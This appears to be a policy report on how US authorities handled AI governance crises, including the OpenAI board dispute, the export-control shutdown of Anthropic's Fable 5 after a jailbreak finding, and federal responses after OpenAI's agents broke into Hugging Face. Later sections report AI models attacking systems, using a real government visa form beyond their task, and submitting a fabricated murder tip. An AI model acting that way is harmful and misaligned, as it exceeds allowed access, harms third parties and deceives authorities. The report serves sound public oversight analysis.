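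None of the four authorities examined whether OpenAI's safety oversight still worked. The nonprofit was supposed to be able to put its mission ahead of commercial interests, but its board had just lost a confrontation with the company's staff and largest investor. Even if the dismissal had nothing to do with safety, future directors had reason to doubt that they could remove a chief executive over a safety dispute. The SEC and the competition authorities had no mandate to consider that problem, and the officials who worked on AI safety had no power to do so. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) was a few weeks old, and the EU was still negotiating its AI Act.

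### The attorneys general and charity law

State officials did have authority over the nonprofit itself. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, even those of charities incorporated elsewhere. Both officials already held these powers in November 2023, but the powers became much more useful when OpenAI wanted to change its structure.

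That effort began with the dismissal and Altman's return, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 after reading about the plan in the news. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to examine it. She also worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had been investigating for about a year and a half when the review ended, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

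In 2025, after pressure from both officials, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI dated 27 October 2025, almost two years after the dismissal, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan.

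On the ladder of responses, this was conditional permission. The attorneys general could ask for a lot because OpenAI needed the new structure to raise money on more conventional terms, and a lawsuit from either of them could have delayed the change. If OpenAI had wanted to keep its old structure, the attorneys general would have had to find a breach of charity law and take the company to court.

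### The safety committee

The most important conditions for safety concern the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025) contains these terms:

- The committee remains part of the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. The chair at the time of the agreement was Zico Kolter, who can observe all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
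- The committee can require safety measures, including halting the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
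- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

Other terms give California a continuing role. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in control of the company or in its mission, and the state can hire experts to review such plans at OpenAI's expense. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

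These terms mostly protect powers that the committee already had. The nonprofit's board had set out the committee's authority in September 2024, and the agreement says that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases. The agreement does stop OpenAI from quietly weakening the committee. But neither attorney general gained the power to halt a release, and the agreement sets no technical test that a model must pass. If the committee approves a dangerous model in good faith, it is hard to see which term OpenAI would have broken.

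The committee's independence is also limited. The conditions required only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to find the second. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026. That left nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, which said OpenAI had met the minimum requirements but not their intent. The overlap itself is a matter of record. OpenAI must train these directors every year on their duties to each board, but training doesn't remove the conflict.

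Another campaign group, Not For Private Gain, welcomed the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions as a "critical foundational requirement". A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nearest thing to a counterexample is Altman's dismissal, which the board had to reverse within a week. The 2025 conditions strengthen the nonprofit's formal rights, which were already strong in 2023, but do little about the threat of mass resignation that defeated the board.

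OpenAI's plan to go public gives the SEC an opening like the one the restructuring gave the states. In May 2026 ten state attorneys general asked the agency to examine OpenAI's filings carefully when the company goes public, according to Bloomberg's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They were concerned about reported links between Altman's personal investments and companies that do business with OpenAI. State pension funds would probably have to buy OpenAI shares once the shares entered the funds' pooled investments. The SEC could affect Altman's position only indirectly, if the disclosures turned shareholders or directors against him.

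### Nvidia in November 2026

At OpenAI, staff and an investor made the board change its mind while governments watched. Three years later, the president of the United States himself pressured the board of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train and run AI models but is not a frontier AI lab.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a leadership crisis at Nvidia. In its account, the New York Times reported on 29 October 2026 that US intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. The woman is described as a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer already accused of helping restricted chips reach China. According to the roundup, Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November, and the board opened an independent investigation.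 The roundup dates his resignation to 12 November, after a report of a second relationship, with an Nvidia executive, and as the board was reportedly preparing to remove him.

On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring Huang back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then lobbied the directors, and the board reinstated Huang on 23 November, 11 days after the resignation. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. He told CNBC that he had spoken "directly and indirectly" with the board, as Mint's *Jensen Huang is back at Nvidia as CEO* reported, but he would not say whether he had joined the board's meeting.

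The directors said that meetings with Huang had satisfied them about his candour, and that they had "received input from senior levels of the United States government", according to Entrepreneur's *Jensen Huang Is Back as Nvidia CEO Just 11 Days After Resigning*. That input left them confident that he posed no national security risk. Investors had also shown that they wanted him back. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after he resigned, and its shares rose more than 31% on the day he returned. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the decision was due to Trump, who had a strong motive to claim credit for it.

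Whether this was jawboning is also debatable, because jawboning requires the possibility of a sanction. Neither Trump nor the board mentioned a threat in their accounts. But the Commerce Department decides which Nvidia chips may go to China, so the directors had reason to stay on good terms with the administration even if nobody mentioned export licences. The administration could also offer an assurance about national security that no private investigator could give. No law required Nvidia to obtain that assurance or the president's approval, yet the intervention had more effect on who ran the company than any inquiry had at OpenAI.

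The binding steps that month concerned chips. On 16 November, 18 days after the first report, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. On the day of Huang's return, it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The timing doesn't prove that the scandal caused either step. Commerce agents had already spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025.

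Congress took up the questions that the board and the president had treated as settled. Huang faced a private hearing and a public one in the first week of December, and did little to reassure lawmakers, according to AP. The Senate Banking Committee held the public hearing on 3 December. Five Democratic senators demanded to know why Trump had "intervened in this extraordinary manner", and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer promised an investigation once Democrats took control in January.

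The crisis also added momentum to legislation already under consideration. Members of both parties wanted to attach restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which Congress regularly passes. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The Republican Speaker of the House and the House Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the final text. The proposals would limit where Nvidia's chips can go but leave the choice of its chief executive to the board.

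## How did the US government take two AI models offline in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 Trump's Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department relied on export controls because no federal law required AI models to have a licence. Within hours Anthropic switched both models off for every user in the world. The department removed the restriction 18 days later.

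| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February and 3 March | The administration designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 2 June | Trump issues an executive order on voluntary government access to new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's directive arrives at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 |
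| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again |
| 27 August | A federal judge strikes down the supply-chain-risk designation |

### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking. Anthropic claimed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. The safety of the public release therefore depended heavily on the classifiers.

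The government had a chance to examine Fable 5 before the launch. Under the executive order of 2 June, developers can choose to let officials examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order does not let the government require a licence or advance approval, as MeriTalk explains. As of late June, officials had not yet published the procedures or said which models were covered, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

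Anthropic said it had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations in the weeks before the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company as saying the government had approved the release. Officials had reportedly also told Anthropic the launch would be the first test of the new order.

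Then researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the researchers' concerns to the White House, and officials called Anthropic on Friday 12 June.

The two sides disagree about what happened on those calls. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. An unnamed official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and another source said the company had dismissed the first warnings. The official also said Anthropic had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could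 not be reached.

A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to the source, officials gave no details of the flaw on the first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Most of these claims come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request or never received one it could act on.

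That afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the directive in a letter to Amodei. He told Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model anywhere or providing it to any foreign person. He set no end date and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

### Why an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone

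The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports that could harm national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the detailed rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually controls a product by publishing a rule that covers every exporter, but it can instead send one company a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China.

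Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer at a California company shows the design of a controlled device to a Canadian colleague on a temporary work visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule.

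Lutnick's letter therefore applied to foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Blocking internet connections from abroad would not have been enough, because a foreign student in Boston connects from an American IP address. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed online.

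Many people also used the models indirectly. A company might have built Fable 5 into its sales software or coding tools, which could pass on a foreign employee's request without Anthropic knowing who had typed it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to trace such connections and, if necessary, disable them.

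Reddie (2026) noted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, because it gave American customers, whom the directive did not target, a reason to complain to their own government. But there was a real practical obstacle to a narrower cut-off. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which would make such a cut-off easier next time.

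### Whether remote access is an export

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that section before. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

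The main difficulty is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send it a question over the internet and get an answer, while its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, stay on servers the customer can't reach. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using software remotely is not an export if the customer gets neither the technology nor the source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its supporters thought the department did not yet have that power.

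The government could argue that access lets foreigners copy the model through distillation, in which a rival lab sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished product, yet the deemed export rule does not cover giving a foreign national the finished product. If the chance of such laborious copying doesn't make sharing the program an export, it is unclear why the chance of distillation should make access to the model one.

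*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers a different argument, that some of the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks might meet that definition, and the user would certainly have received it. But most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with hacking. To justify banning all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disputed whether they could.

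The order's worldwide scope is also hard to reconcile with the rule on military intelligence, which concerns particular countries. Lutnick applied the requirement to Canadians and Britons as well as to Chinese and Russians. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for such a broad application, although it thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis to the fear of foreign military use.

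Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible", but he wrote before the letter became public and had to guess what it covered. The Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review analyses, which appeared after its release, are more sceptical. An export order covering the model weights themselves would have been easier to defend, but it would not have affected ordinary users' access.

### How serious was the flaw?

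Lutnick wrote that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. He did not explain how, or describe the flaw that had alarmed officials. Sacks later said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable, and other officials claimed that it gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said that by the evening of 12 June it had received only verbal evidence.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said such work belonged to another part of the department and pointed to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

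Anthropic called the finding a "narrow" jailbreak, which unlocks a specific behaviour. Security researchers worry more about a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and nobody had found one for Fable 5. On 12 June the company said that the technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In a fuller account on 30 June, it acknowledged that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them.

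By then Anthropic had repeated the tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit code. If these results are right, removing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could have used a competitor's product. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already asked the government on 14 June to lift the restrictions.

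The tests are not conclusive, because Anthropic ran them itself and they covered only the examples in Amazon's report. Officials had to consider what else the technique might unlock, and they had much less time. But Anthropic said that CAISI had also tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, so if Anthropic reported its view accurately, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the shutdown.

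More broadly, Anthropic objected to the standard for recalling a model. It does not believe any developer can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak. It argued that the leading labs could hardly release anything new if one narrow finding were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. This argument is strongest if officials would treat every lab the same way, but Rozenshtein reported that they had no plans to restrict comparable models.

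Both sides accepted that governments should sometimes be able to stop a release. Days before the June directive, Amodei had proposed letting the government block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic wanted Congress to create a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the directive met none of those conditions.

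### How the controls ended

Anthropic complied and negotiated. Its technical staff visited the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the two sides spoke almost every day. During the talks, four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned Lutnick in the US House of Representatives' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, who would decide whether to restore access and what Anthropic had to do to have it restored. They also asked whether he had followed the consultation steps in the 2018 Act before treating the models as an emerging technology, and requested answers by 26 June.

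On that day Lutnick partly relaxed the order. He cited "significant progress" and let a list of American "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Although Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, it came back first because the government could vet a short list of organisations but not the public. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the original ban had also shut out cyber defenders working for international partners.

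The remaining controls ended on 30 June. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Lutnick described the previous two weeks as a joint effort "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. However, the classifier would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine programming.

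Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. The government had thus moved from a halt order to something close to conditional permission, although it negotiated the conditions privately and many concerned models that did not yet exist.

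The company had also begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's own account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. Officials had no agreed scale on 12 June, so they and Anthropic could disagree about whether the same finding was an emergency.

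### The supply-chain-risk designation

Some observers suspected that the June order was punishment, because the administration had already tried to cut Anthropic off from government work. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

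Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's instruction to the agencies. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to pause a designation the Pentagon had made under a different rule. The appeals court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during a conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

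In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found the government's actions unlawful and said that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate", as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the record that officials had submitted to justify their actions "slim". The separate case in Washington was still pending, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

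The ruling concerned the events of February and March, so it cannot show why Lutnick acted in June. Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. But the original warning came from Amazon, which had a financial stake in Anthropic's success, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls in less than three weeks. Hostility may have made officials quicker to assume the worst without being the reason they acted.

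### The request to OpenAI

The government also limited a release by OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, this time without an order. On 24 June Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the administration had asked the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few trusted partners first. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office. OpenAI complied on 26 June.

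OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" while it helped the government develop a repeatable process, and said such vetting should not become the long-term default. CNA reported that Altman accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

The request was jawboning, or informal government pressure. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just watched the Commerce Department take a competitor's best models off the market with a single letter. HSF Kramer questioned how voluntary the review system created on 2 June could be after that. The request also weakens the theory that the administration only wanted to hurt Anthropic, although officials talked to OpenAI before its launch and sent Anthropic an order after its models were released.

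### Speed without published criteria

The models went offline three days after their release, which is as long as the US took to ground the 737 MAX, and on the same day that officials first raised the problem with the company. Most people learned of the flaw and the shutdown at the same time, so there was no delay between public disclosure and the response. This makes the case hard to compare with a plane crash or a bank run, because officials acted on a private tip rather than on news that everyone had.

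The government acted quickly partly because a single department could withdraw a product worldwide without asking a judge or consulting other departments. Kessler said the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review export licence applications, did not have to approve an "is informed" letter, and that this one had gone through no interagency review.

Anthropic knew less about how to end the halt than airlines did after the door plug accident in 2024, when the FAA told them what to inspect. The letter explained how to apply for a licence but gave no technical standard that Fable 5 had to meet. In August, US senators complained in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the department and the company had settled the matter "outside of public view". Other developers could see that a better classifier and a set of promises had been enough for Anthropic, but not how much each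 had counted.

It was also unclear how a company could appeal. HSF Kramer suggested that cooperation may work better than a lawsuit, and Anthropic's experience supports that advice. It recovered its models in 18 days but waited six months for a final ruling on the Pentagon's designation. A company losing customers every day has little reason to spend months challenging the government's authority in court. But if it cooperates instead, the next company still won't know whether that authority would survive a legal challenge.

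One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. The American legal technology company, which has staff in Canada, argued that the department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, and the court never decided whether letting a foreigner ask Fable 5 a question is an export.

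## What did the US government do after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged a few days later that its models were responsible. The federal government announced no halt order, although a month earlier the Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models offline within hours of raising a problem with the company. The first publicly known action that legally bound OpenAI was a demand for information, 90 days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

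| Date in 2026 | Days since disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 0 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 23 July | 7 | Two House members propose letting the government order AI shutdowns |
| 18 August | 33 | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training |
| September | – | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI |
| 29 September | 75 | Trump and six companies sign the voluntary White House Accord |
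| 30 September | 76 | The FTC confirms that it is investigating AI labs |
| 4 October | 80 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| 9 October | 85 | The Force tells labs that reporting incidents is "not optional" |
| 14 October | 90 | The FTC sends compulsory demands to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 4 December | 141 | Congress has still passed no AI safety statute |

In June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting who could use two models that were already on the market. That approach would have been a poor fit in July, because the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model. A licence requirement for foreign users does little to control a model that has no customers yet, although it could affect a lab's foreign employees.

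### OpenAI's pauses and the first moves in Congress

OpenAI restricted its own work before any federal agency did. On 18 August it said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In late September, after a further incident, it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It also delayed the launch of its newest model over safety concerns, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). These pauses may have limited the danger more than anything the federal government did in the same weeks, but OpenAI chose their scope and could end them without anyone's permission.

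OpenAI had also begun to publish more about its failures. In mid-September it released its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). The following week it disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites, including those of the SEC and the Census Bureau. OpenAI said the models had read only public information and had not compromised the sites. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack was still the most serious unexpected behaviour the company had seen.

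In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded with the shutdown bill. It would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hawley, a Republican who already had his own bill on testing advanced AI, opened his inquiry in September. Neither the shutdown bill nor the inquiry restricted what OpenAI could do.

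### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI, and an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use it. The Accord is a single page, and signing it was voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four layers of protection:

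- Internal controls monitor models during training and use for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the same controls and monitoring.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

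The promise to prevent hacking addresses the kind of failure that happened in July. It is less clear how an auditor would judge whether a company had kept it, because the signatories had agreed to meet regularly to establish standards but had not yet written any. An oversight committee also does not guarantee control, since OpenAI already had a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release when the attack happened.

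The meetings could themselves create an antitrust problem, because competitors who agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking the law. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the labs' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute could require the same safeguards without asking rivals to negotiate them, but the Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

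President Biden had also obtained voluntary safety promises from leading AI companies, in July and September 2023. After the 2026 Accord was signed, officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

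On that timetable, a company could hire its auditor 93 days after signing and still be on time. That isn't slow for a company building an audit programme from nothing, but its models would keep running in the meantime. Missing a date would carry no legal penalty. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", and whether it works in practice depends on whether companies fear embarrassment, or retaliation from the administration.

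It is hard to say how much the Hugging Face attack contributed to the Accord. By the signing, it was one of several incidents. On 12 September, 58 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Dario Amodei published a call for oversight and a slower pace of development, and Altman agreed within hours. Three days later the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House. The midterm elections were also approaching. The sequence suggests that the industry's warnings prompted the meeting, but they would have been easier to dismiss if no agent had yet attacked anyone.

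### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October. It has four leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

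The Force coordinates other parts of the government and has no statutory authority of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It cannot fine a lab or order one to stop work, but its leaders can use the powers of the agencies they run. For example, Ferguson's agency can compel a company to hand over documents, and the Pentagon decides which AI products it buys.

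Trump gave the Force 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to recommend what role the government should play. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force is also reviewing how agencies learn of breaches, jailbreaks and other failures, and how they could respond better, including by using powers they already hold.

The recommendations are due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with Trump's announcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts instead from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting. That makes the deadline 12 February. Both dates are more than six months after Hugging Face's disclosure, and acting on the recommendations would take more time.

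At that meeting the Force assigned Michael to design a system for labs to warn the government about incidents, and put Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, in charge of a working group on the Accord. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account that Bloomberg obtained, the participants did not discuss new laws or rules.

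The following day, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this new attention to incident reporting may matter more than the incidents that prompted it, because a shared record of the facts would make AI harms easier to deal with. Officials will get such a record only if labs report embarrassing cases as well as harmless ones.

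### The visa applications and the reporting demand

The Force made its first public demand after a separate set of incidents at Anthropic. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the department's website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted it. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

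The model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, but sources differ on the year of the August applications. MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, dates all 20 to between May and August 2026, while PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025. The State Department therefore learned of the August applications either about two months or more than a year late.

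In another test, on 18 July, a Claude model found a website collecting tips on an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. The model submitted a made-up sighting of a possible suspect near the crime scene, according to PJ Media. A spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The company said the model seemed to have been producing example content for its task and had not been trying to mislead anyone.

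In July, Anthropic began searching records of its models' past tests, which is how it found most of these cases. It started with cybersecurity tests and later included any test in which a model could have reached the internet. The company said it had found nothing as serious as the cybersecurity incidents it had reported that summer. A lab that searches its records this thoroughly will find more incidents to disclose than one that doesn't, so the number a company discloses is a poor measure of how safe its models are.

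The Force responded on 9 October, the day after Anthropic contacted the State Department. Its leaders said that notifying the authorities and repairing the damage was "not optional" and was a critical national security responsibility. They told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public and to remedy any harm. They said all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, correct them quickly and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and that they would not tolerate delays or inadequate repairs.

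The statement named neither penalties for companies that disobeyed nor a way to enforce the demand, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish report based on Axios's coverage. The demand also went further than California's SB 53, which would not treat the visa applications or the false murder tip as a reportable loss of control, because nobody was hurt.

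The demand was therefore legally only a statement, but in practice it came close to jawboning, because its signatories controlled real powers and had hinted that they might use them. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described it as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers, and attributed it to the visa incident. The Hugging Face attack, disclosed 85 days earlier, had shown the same weakness on a larger scale. The two reactions are hard to compare, however, because the Force had existed for only five of those days. Officials may have acted quickly in October because they now had a body ready to respond and because the incident involved the government's own website.

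Clayton suggested on 17 October that firmer rules could follow. He said Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", and told AI companies that if their products hack websites, "you are responsible". MeriTalk reported that the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

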